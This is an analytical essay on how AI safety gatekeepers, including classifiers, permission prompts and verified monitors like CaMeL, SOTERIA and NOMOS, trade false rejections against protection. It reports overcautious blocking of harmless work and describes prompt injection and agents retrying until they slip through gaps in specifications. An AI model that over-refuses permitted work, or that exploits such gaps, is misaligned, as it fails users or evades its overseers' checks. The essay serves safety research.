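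Outside pressure led a company to strengthen a safeguard here, whereas false alarms and interruptions led people to weaken one in Guam, Tempe and the German factories. Users lost access for 19 days during the suspension. If the safeguards divert 5% of sessions, they would take about 380 days of normal service to divert as many sessions as the suspension did. Users could turn to Opus 4.8 in both cases, so the loss per session was probably similar. A developer that fears another suspension may rationally accept many false rejections. That reasoning depends on the government being willing to act again, and Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious enough to justify the first order.

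### What the 85% measures

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

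The 85% reduction applies to all biology fallbacks, whether right or wrong, although most of the ones removed were probably false rejections. It doesn't cover cybersecurity or coding. If 5% of sessions fell back before the update, half of them because of biology, the total would drop to about 2.9%, a reduction of 42%. Anthropic has not said what share of fallbacks biology accounted for.

The 85% figure is also not enough to tell whether the classifier became more precise or merely less strict. Suppose it used to block 1,000 biology requests a day, 900 of them harmless and 100 rightly blocked. After the update, it blocks 150. The table shows two ways this could happen.

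| | Harmless requests blocked | Concerning requests blocked | Concerning requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| After, if only precision improved | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| After, if it became equally lax about everything | 135 | 15 | 85 |

Anthropic's account suggests that its classifier became both more precise and more permissive. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) calls the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Anthropic says the new version is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons. But the company's diagram also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin towards dual-use content, so the classifier now allows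 some requests that it used to block as a precaution.

A rule change that blocks less is loosening if it also protects less. Allowing a question about giraffes removes almost no protection. The loss could be larger near the new boundary, where attackers try to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

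Settling the question would require running the old and new classifiers on the same two sets of requests, one harmless and one concerning. If the new classifier blocked far fewer of the harmless requests and just as many of the concerning ones, the gain was precision. The concerning set should include disguised requests, because the effects of a thinner margin would probably show up there first. Outsiders could easily test the harmless set, for instance by repeating the anonymous test with more questions. Testing the concerning set requires an organization that can safely hold dangerous questions, such as a government testing institute.

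The update also came with a better fallback. Biology requests that Fable 5 does not answer now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Users lose less from each remaining rejection, but the better fallback does not change how many there are. Jäger and colleagues suggested the same remedy for their slow robot.

### After August

Users can't disable the classifiers the way a machine operator can disable a guard. They can turn off automatic switching, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation. They can also edit the request, choose another company's model, or apply for special access. Anthropic offers verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists, whose work the classifiers interrupt most. These programmes loosen the classifiers' restrictions only for people the company has checked.

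On its help page, Anthropic still tells users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It reports that false positives were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier AI development as of September 2026. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it charges for requests in those three areas even if the classifier blocks them before the model has written anything. Such blocks were free at launch. A biologist can now be charged for a harmless question that the classifier blocks, though such mistakes should be less common than in June.

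The safeguards have also spread to other models as those models have improved. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable, so it has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has revised its gatekeeper several times since June and still uses it.

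### Narrower filters and OpenAI's rerouting

Anthropic's earlier classifiers rejected far fewer requests, mainly because they screened for a much narrower range of content. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used AI models to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. A prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Adding the improved version increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more request in 260, and increased computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

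The checks in that system may have reduced its value more than the refusals did. If a refused request is worth nothing, the refusals reduce the value delivered by about 0.4%, while every request requires the extra computation, which is the term *k* in the earlier formula for guarded value.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), mainly aims to reduce this computation. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more thorough check. If the thorough check takes 100 units of computation, the lightweight one takes 1, and 2% of requests are flagged, the average is 3 units per request instead of 100. The lightweight check can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with running their full classifier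 on everything, and a refusal rate of 0.05% of production traffic.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch, describes the same arrangement in Opus 5. A small probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model checks the requests it flags. Opus 5's cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent than Fable 5's.

A refusal rate of 0.05% of traffic and a fallback rate of nearly 5% of sessions aren't directly comparable, but the different units probably don't explain the whole gap. The 2026 classifiers looked for a narrow range of weapons-related content, while Fable 5's launch classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry and a broad range of hacking tasks. A narrow filter's low false-rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that a gatekeeper covering everything an AI might do would also have a low one.

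OpenAI introduced such a fallback four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. When its systems flag a user of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, for possible risky cybersecurity work, they reroute that user's requests to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI says in its documentation that legitimate security work can be flagged by mistake, and that affected users can verify their identity to regain access. It expects the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but does not say how often it reroutes users by mistake. Security work is a small part of all coding, so the measures could affect a very small portion of total traffic and still affect a large portion of security researchers' work.

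### Permission prompts for agents

An AI agent that edits files and runs commands can do damage that a chatbot can't, so developers first asked users to approve or reject its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before many actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. If only one proposed action in 1,000 were harmful, an attentive user who blocked nothing else would approve 99.9%. Most of the 7% that users reject are probably cases where the agent misunderstood the task. To tell whether users are paying attention, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions they approve. But each harmless prompt takes time, and someone who has approved hundreds in a row has little reason to expect the next one to matter.

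Many users stop requiring agents to ask for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have replaced approval in advance with supervision as the agent works, rather than simply bypassing oversight. Supervision can catch a bad plan, but it's too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

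Anthropic has offered two main substitutes for permission prompts. The first is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and websites the agent can reach. The agent can act inside it without asking, because the restrictions limit the damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use. Sandboxing doesn't require judging whether each command is wise, so it avoids many false rejections, but it can't prevent harm to anything the agent has legitimate access to.

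The other substitute, auto mode, gives the decision to a classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic presents auto mode as safer than no checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

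At a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. If each wrongful block ended the task, more than half of these tasks would fail. In auto mode, however, the agent learns that the action was blocked and looks for a safer way to continue. It stops to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so most wrongful blocks should only make the agent find another approach.

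## Would a verified gatekeeper reject more of a general agent's work?

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode only has to judge which actions look dangerous. A verified gatekeeper must reject every action it can't prove safe, so it could reject many more safe actions. The effect on an agent's work depends partly on how long its tasks are.

### Rejections in long tasks

Let *f* be the false-rejection rate, the share of safe actions that the gatekeeper rejects. If false rejections are independent and a task takes *n* safe actions, the task runs uninterrupted with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

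| Actions in the task | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

A task ten times as long needs one-tenth the false-rejection rate to have the same chance of running without interruption. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, only about 2% of 1,000-action tasks would do so.

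An agent may be able to continue a task after an interruption. If it finds another way forward after a share *r* of rejections, it finishes with probability (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>. With *f* at 1% and *r* at 99%, it would finish 90% of 1,000-action tasks, the same as if the gatekeeper made one false rejection in 10,000 actions and the agent never recovered. Helping the agent recover can therefore raise the completion rate as much as making the gatekeeper more accurate.

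False rejections interrupt fewer tasks if they come in clusters. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks of 1,000 actions each, and the gatekeeper falsely rejects 0.1% of the actions, or 1,000 in total. These rejections interrupt about 630 tasks if they fall at random, but at most 50 if they come in groups of 20, with each group inside a single task.

Those 50 tasks are probably much harder to save, though, because a bad rule will block the agent on every attempt, while a small change to the action may be enough to get past a chance rejection. Clustering therefore helps most users but can make the agent useless to a few, like the biologists whose sessions with Fable 5 kept falling back to Opus.

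*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives an example of such a rule. The paper's software turns a company's written policy into rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a payment service. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The software turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues applied the rule to recordings of an unguarded agent's successful conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition on the tool that reconnects a phone line would have refused none of 44 tool calls. The average refusal rate for the two tools is about 50%, which is far from the rate for either.

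### Why flight control is easier

Someone who builds a gatekeeper for a general agent starts with much less than the designers of Auto GCAS did. They had a good model of one aircraft, a map of the terrain, a clear definition of the accident they wanted to prevent, and a manoeuvre that nearly always prevents it.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate them, which means including everything that could happen, even at the expense of including some things that couldn't. An agent that sends emails affects the world through the people who read them. If the model can't predict how a reader will react, it has to allow for many reactions. Almost any email could lead to harm if the reader reacts badly enough, so a gatekeeper using such a model would reject most emails.

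Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and they suggest using several specifications at once. This protects against a mistake in any one specification, but it can multiply false rejections. If an action must satisfy ten specifications and each wrongly rejects a different 1% of safe actions, the gatekeeper rejects 10% of safe actions.

Even a short policy can be vague enough to affect how much a gatekeeper rejects. Yu and colleagues studied a simulated airline agent whose policy requires the customer to confirm each change to a booking. Of the 353 changes an unguarded agent made, 66% broke the policy if every change needs its own confirmation, but 37% did if one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together. A gatekeeper that enforced the strict reading would therefore block about 100 changes that the lenient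 reading allows.

The third difference is the fallback. BubbleSort can finish the fast program's job, but nobody has a simple, verified program that can finish an arbitrary research project or software migration. The fallback is often to stop, so its value per hour is zero, or negative if stopping leaves a database half converted. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tests a guardrail that steers an agent back to safety instead of just refusing. The tests covered simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, and the same guardrail can protect different agents. But it learns both its monitor and its recovery policy from data, so its fallback lacks the proof that a Simplex fallback would have.

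### A gatekeeper that consults many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gatekeeper that can work without the correct world model being known. It uses many theories, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. As observations come in, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each theory is correct, and this updated probability is called the posterior.

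Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is right, without knowing which. If the gatekeeper averages the theories' predictions, it may miss a danger that only the right theory predicts. If it always uses the theory that predicts the most danger, it can't underestimate the danger, but a single absurd theory can make it block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave out theories that are too implausible.

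The gatekeeper ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects the action if any kept theory predicts a probability of harm above a threshold *C*. Here is an example with four theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the combined posterior so far | Predicted probability of harm |
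|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 4% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 30% |

Suppose the threshold is 2%. With *α* at 10%, the gatekeeper keeps only theories A and B and allows the action. With *α* at 5%, it also keeps theory C and rejects the action, even though the average prediction across all four theories is 1.1%. The rejection is correct if C is true and mistaken if A or B is true.

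The guarantee depends on how much probability the true theory, *i*\*, had before any observations. Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* < *δ*·*P*(*i*\*), then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every step and for every action,

*P*(harm according to the true theory) ≤ the highest *P*(harm) among the theories kept.

The proof uses the fact that observations are unlikely to be strong evidence against the true theory. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever drops below *δ* times its starting probability is at most *δ*. Unless that happens, the gatekeeper always keeps the true theory, so the highest prediction among the theories it keeps can't be lower than the true theory's prediction.

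This guarantee requires a lot of caution. Suppose there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, and the designers want 95% confidence. Then *α* must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000, so a theory with a posterior of only 1 in 20,000 can block an action. With a million theories, a posterior of 1 in 20 million could block it. A general agent needs a rich set of theories because the true one must be among them. A richer set usually gives each theory a smaller starting probability.

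Evidence will eventually rule out many false alarms, but some theories fit all the data so far and still predict harm from harmless actions. One such theory might predict disaster the first time the agent uses a new tool. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would count against such theories.

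Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. On average, an arm pays one unit for each of its features that is on a hidden list, with random noise around that average. The agent knows each arm's features but has to infer which of 1,024 possible lists is the hidden one. If a single payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is close to the average payout of the best arm, so the arms that pay most are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

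With *α* close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the threshold *C* didn't solve this, because the gatekeeper tended to overestimate the danger. With *α* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at the loosest threshold, explosions ended so many games early that reward began to fall. At intermediate values of *α*, the gatekeeper performed much like a simpler one that averages the theories' predictions.

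With 1,024 equally likely theories, the bound gives no guarantee unless *α* is below about 1 in 1,000. Above that, the gatekeeper may still work well, but this is unproven. The experiment probably exaggerates the conflict between safety and usefulness for ordinary work, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately defined harm as a very high payout, whereas most useful edits to a spreadsheet are not among the most dangerous.

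Long tasks also require a stricter threshold for each action. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. To keep the total risk of a 1,000-action task below 1%, the average risk per action must stay below about 0.001%. A longer task therefore gives the gatekeeper more actions to check and makes it more likely to reject each one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar guardrail, called Scientist AI, for other AI systems, including powerful agents. It would reject an action if the estimated risk is too high. It could also reject questions based on a very improbable premise, because its estimates for such questions are unreliable. Rejecting them is prudent, but it would block some harmless work on unusual situations.

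A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), measures how much an answer would raise the probability of harm compared with not answering. This should prevent one kind of false rejection. If harm has a 2% chance of happening whatever the system does, a gatekeeper with a fixed limit of 1% would withhold every answer, while one that measures the increase would not. The proposal also separates the limit for each answer from the limit for the whole deployment. For agents, it also needs a fallback, a conservative default action to take when a proposed action looks too risky.

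### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

Some defences that offer guarantees already run on language-model agents. One of the best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 to stop prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees anything from outside. A second model reads the emails and web pages and returns values the program needs, such as a date or an address, but can't change the program. An interpreter runs the program and enforces limits on data access.

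This guarantees that the planner alone decides which tools run, in what order and under what conditions, so an attacker can't add a step that sends a password to a stranger. The separation doesn't guarantee correct values. A malicious web page could trick the second model into returning the wrong address, and the program would use it. CaMeL's rules about data can prevent some of these attacks. But the design doesn't guarantee that the plan is good or its effects harmless, so it guarantees much less than Dalrymple and colleagues want.

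The CaMeL evaluation used AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. According to Yu and colleagues, the headline result was that the agent solved 77% of tasks with the defence and 84% without it, a competitiveness ratio of 0.92. Across the six model configurations in the main evaluation, the defence lowered the share of tasks solved by 3 to 32 percentage points.

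Blocked actions probably don't account for all of this loss. For example, if someone asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a colleague's email, the planner has to write the program without having read the email. Foerster and colleagues describe such tasks as a fundamental limitation of the design.

The limitation matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a planner that can't look at the screen must prepare for everything that might appear there. An AgentDojo plan has about 5 tool calls on average, while the plans that Foerster and colleagues generated for computer use have 41. About half of each computer-use plan consists of alternatives that the agent never uses.

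The test used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the tasks that a program can score automatically. With the defence, it solved 31 of these 109 (28%) on the first attempt. It solved 62 (57%) within five attempts, but a user would benefit from the extra attempts only if something could recognise the successful one. The 28% may slightly understate the guarded agent's performance, because the comparison leaves out tasks that only the guarded agent could solve.

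Better planning recovered more than a third of the tasks lost to the defence, without changing the guarantee. On 60 tasks that a smaller model had solved without the defence, the original version of CaMeL solved 4 on the first attempt. It solved 25 after Foerster and colleagues instructed the planner to check the screen before each action and prepare alternatives.

### Checking agents against written policies

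A growing number of systems check an agent's actions against formal rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that symbolic rules can provide guarantees, while a language model acting as a judge can only make violations less likely.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines such rules with a verified plan. For each kind of work, a language model translates the written policy into logical formulas, and people check them and add any that are missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. For each request, the agent writes a plan with branches, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every tool receives valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. For example, a plan to cancel a flight booking fails if it doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. When a plan fails, the agent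 repairs it and submits it again.

While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a formula. The agent can then look at the plan for another way to continue, which a simple refusal doesn't provide.

The table compares task completion with and without each defence. The Soteria results are for Claude Opus 4.6, and NOMOS used a much smaller model, so the rows don't show which system is better.

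| Defence and task | Reported by | Unguarded | Guarded | Competitiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Yu and colleagues | 84% | 77% | 0.92 |
| Soteria, airline service | He and colleagues | 64% | 88% | 1.38 |
| Soteria, retail service | He and colleagues | 53.5% | 90.4% | 1.69 |
| Soteria, long tasks with many tools | He and colleagues | 30.2% | 18.6% | 0.62 |
| NOMOS, airline service | Yu and colleagues | 39.2% | 47.6% | 1.21 |
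| NOMOS, retail service | Yu and colleagues | 52.4% | 50.2% | 0.96 |
| NOMOS, harmless banking tasks | Yu and colleagues | 79.2% | 70.8% | 0.89 |

A ratio above 1 is possible because breaking the policy in customer service often means failing the task. If an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, the final database is wrong. A gatekeeper that blocks the cancellation gives the agent a chance to get it right.

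Blocking bad actions accounts for only part of Soteria's gains, because the guarded agent also has a plan and a library of standard procedures. To separate these effects, He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, using two other models. Adding the monitor to an agent that already had verified plans raised task completion from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. In this test, the monitor doesn't seem to have reduced task completion.

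The long tasks came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work with files, documents and command lines. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded and 8 with Soteria, so some of the drop could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse with Soteria, but the other two models did not. Unguarded Opus obeyed every formula in only 5 of its 13 completed tasks, so Soteria is ahead if breaking a formula counts as failure. But one formula requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Skipping this step is a violation even if the file is perfect, so some of the violations may have been harmless.

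Soteria had no violations in any test, but its monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected and added formulas while checking the results. Yu and colleagues used a separate, handwritten set of rules to check NOMOS. With the gate in place, 2.6% of the agent's changes on airline tasks and 6.9% on retail tasks still broke the policy, mostly because the enforced rules didn't cover all of it.

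The same separate, handwritten rules give a rough measure of false rejections. They refused all 228 of the unguarded agent's calls that NOMOS would have refused on the airline tasks, and 153 of the 159 on the retail tasks. Measured against the policy, few of NOMOS's refusals were false rejections.

The banking loss in the table is small enough to be chance, since there were only 16 tasks, but the gate caused losses of up to 76 percentage points in other parts of AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all the loss to rules about information that the agent finds by reading. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before would block the payment. It would also block the payment if an attacker had forged the bill, and it can't distinguish the two cases.

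On the Slack tasks, one repaired rule reduced the attacks that the agent carried out from 15 in 105 to none, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 57% to 14%. Finding something out and then acting on it is a large part of what people want from a general agent, so this kind of rule would be a serious handicap. Yu and colleagues, who work for a company and had access to the attacks, also wrote the policies for these tasks, so another policy might offer a better trade-off between blocking attacks and completing harmless tasks.

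### Why the rejection rate could be lower

Some features of digital work should make a gatekeeper less restrictive than it would be in a car. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers another 20 metres during a one-second check, but a draft email can wait. If each check takes 30 seconds, a task with 200 actions takes an extra 100 minutes. That delay would be unacceptable in a live chat with a customer or when fighting a cyberattack, but it is often fine overnight. When there is time, the gatekeeper can keep searching for a proof instead of rejecting the action when a timer runs out.

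Agents can also revise what the gatekeeper rejects. In a test of Soteria on airline tasks, 48.5% of plans passed the verifier at the first attempt, but 95.6% passed within eight retries. If every attempt had an independent 48.5% chance of passing, more than 99% would have passed, so some problems persisted across attempts. Without the library of standard procedures, only 63% of plans passed in the end, because many failures required the agent to redesign the whole plan. With the library, the remaining failures were mostly errors in the plan's syntax.

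Revision adds to the cost of running an agent. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it, partly because the agent made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the long tasks, which needed only one plan, the agent cost less than half as much with Soteria as without it.

Retries could also weaken safety if the world model or specification contains a gap, because an agent that keeps trying until something passes is more likely to find it. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that learn to exploit errors in the estimate of risk. If the world model and specification are correct, retries are safe, since a sound gatekeeper will never admit a dangerous action.

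AI can help write the models, specifications and proofs, and an agent could supply a proof with each action. This would make formal checking practical in many more places, but errors in AI-written rules can also cause false rejections. In NOMOS, 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline had structural defects, as did 7 of the 53 for retail. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so every conversation would have been stuck at the first step. A larger model also made mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools. Simple automatic checks caught both rules before they blocked anything.

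### The dispute over feasibility

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build sound models of open-ended situations that are precise enough to be useful. They ask what a sound model of human psychology would look like, and how much economically valuable work AI could do if it were limited to what people can formally verify. Some also complain that supporters point to general AI when they argue that the approach is needed, and to closed, well-understood systems when they argue that it is possible.

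Supporters concede that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. They see more promise in managing electricity grids and supply chains. They also point out that a sound model need not be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound as long as the temperature does stay below 50, and that prediction is enough to prove that it will stay below a safety limit of 60.

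The reply answers the objection about soundness, but how much the gatekeeper rejects depends on how loose the model is. If the safety limit were 45 degrees, the gatekeeper could not prove anything safe with the same model, even if the real temperature never went above 30. Supporters' own ideas for DNA synthesis have this problem. A gatekeeper could refuse any sequence that encodes a protein that could help a virus enter human cells. It wouldn't need to simulate a whole human body, but it would also block some gene therapies and other useful drugs.

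Supporters hope to cover a wide range of work by building many narrow systems, with AI helping to write the models. This may be enough for work within one field, but even a small gap in coverage can affect many of a general agent's tasks. Suppose formal models cover 95% of an agent's steps. If the uncovered steps fell at random, a 50-step task would have only an 8% chance of being fully covered. In practice, the uncovered steps would cluster in certain kinds of task. The models might cover every step of scheduling power stations, but fail to cover even the first email in a negotiation with a supplier.

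## How can a gatekeeper reject less without guaranteeing less?

We may never have a sound and precise model of some tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier. But many false rejections come from how a gatekeeper checks, and engineers have found ways to remove some of these without weakening the guarantee.

Such an improvement can look like loosening the guarantee, because the gatekeeper blocks fewer actions in both cases. The guarantee is unchanged if every action the revised gatekeeper admits is still safe under the same world model, specification and risk threshold. In that case, the newly admitted actions were previously false rejections. In the earlier notation, *A*<sub>ok</sub> has grown but still lies inside *A*<sub>safe</sub>.

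A change to the world model needs more care, because an auditor can't apply the test without knowing why the engineers made the change. Suppose the engineers certified a car's brakes for 4 m/s², then tested them in all conditions and found that the brakes never deliver less than 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the required distance falls from 60 metres to about 43, and the guarantee is as strong as before because the evidence supports the new figure. If the engineers had instead chosen 6 because passengers complained about the braking, the gatekeeper would behave the same way but the guarantee would be weaker.

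### Checking a plan instead of a set

A standard Simplex system checks whether the next state lies in a set that engineers proved recoverable in advance, and that set is usually too small. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this set with a simulation in each cycle. The advanced controller proposes a command, and the fallback adds the commands it would issue afterwards, such as those that bring a car to a halt. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays within its safety constraints and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

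The system is safe because the module always holds a plan that it has already checked. Nobody has to verify the fallback, and it can even be wrong, because a bad plan leads to a rejection rather than a crash.

In the earlier braking example, this check would cut the required distance from 60 metres to about 35 if the engineers had certified weak braking only because they couldn't prove anything stronger. If they certified it to allow for wet brakes, the simulation must also cover wet brakes, and the distance stays at 60 metres.

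A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan. A system that met these conditions would block no command that keeps it inside the viability kernel. Real planners and checkers don't fully meet them, but engineers can replace the fallback with a better planner without proving anything new about that planner.

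They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle about 21 to 27 kilometres across and try to fly straight to the other side. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed for encounters between two aircraft. The table shows the closest any two aircraft came when the networks flew them without a decision module, and when the module enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet.

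| Aircraft | Networks without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but overcautious, turning the aircraft so far aside that no two came within a mile of each other. With the module in control, the aircraft flew much straighter and passed just outside the limit. With three or 15 aircraft, the same networks were unsafe, and the module corrected them.

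This design needs much more computation at runtime. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. The module makes a decision every two seconds, so a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead. The aircraft need almost a minute to reach the centre of the larger circle. Longer plans would require faster or parallel computing. If a check runs out of time, the system follows its stored plan.

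The engineers no longer have to trust the fallback, but they do have to trust that the simulator and the rule for deciding that the end of a plan is safe indefinitely are both accurate. For the F-16s, the rule was that the aircraft must be flying almost level and moving apart for several seconds. If sensors are noisy or outside forces disturb the system, the module has to compute every position the system might reach instead of running a single simulation. For seven simulated robots, that computation took about 2 milliseconds.

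In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) have the advanced controller supply the plan itself. In their demonstration, a person drove a model race car by remote control. The specification was that the car must not pass a clock tower at less than 2 m/s. The fallback was to brake to a halt before the tower. It could guarantee this only at speeds up to 1.66 m/s at the start, and the limit fell as the car got closer.

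A gatekeeper that kept the car within the fallback's limits would never have let it reach 2 m/s, so the car could not have passed the tower. Abate and colleagues' gatekeeper let the car exceed those limits once the driver's commands formed a plan certain to get it past the tower fast enough. When the driver later gave commands that might have left the car too slow, the gatekeeper carried out the stored plan instead, and the car passed at the required speed.

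The gatekeeper had to delay the driver's controls by a quarter of a second to examine several commands together. Such a delay would rarely matter for a software agent. In the Soteria system, an agent already submits a complete plan before it acts. Abate and colleagues also suggest that the gatekeeper could store each state for which it has verified a plan, so that the region it recognises as safe would grow with use.

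### Choosing among several fallbacks

Between 30 and 35 metres from the obstacle, the car in the earlier example can swerve but can't stop. Suppose engineers verify one fallback that brakes and another that swerves when the next lane is clear. The gatekeeper can then admit any action that leaves at least one of them able to keep the car safe. The guarantee is the same because each fallback has its own proof.

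Jäger and colleagues built such a system in 2026 for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its two fallbacks are versions of the same steering rule. The 1 m/s version can recover from more situations, but the 1.5 m/s version usually recovers sooner. The decision module checks whether either fallback could recover the robot after the proposed command, and it can switch between them during a recovery.

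The module also adapts the recoverable set to the path ahead. Before deployment, the researchers computed a separate set for each range of curvature. On the road, the module uses only the sets for the bends the robot could meet during a recovery, so a sharp corner elsewhere on the route doesn't restrict the robot.

In 1,000 simulations of each arrangement, the advanced controller's steering was reversed for three seconds per run. The robot never strayed more than 1 metre from its path.

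| Fallbacks available | Average distance from path at takeover | Largest distance at takeover | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.8 s |
| Faster only | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.5 s |

With both fallbacks, the advanced controller could drift about 8% further on average before the module took over than it could with the slower fallback alone. The gain was modest, but the two fallbacks were very similar. A pair suited to quite different situations, such as braking and swerving, would probably help more.

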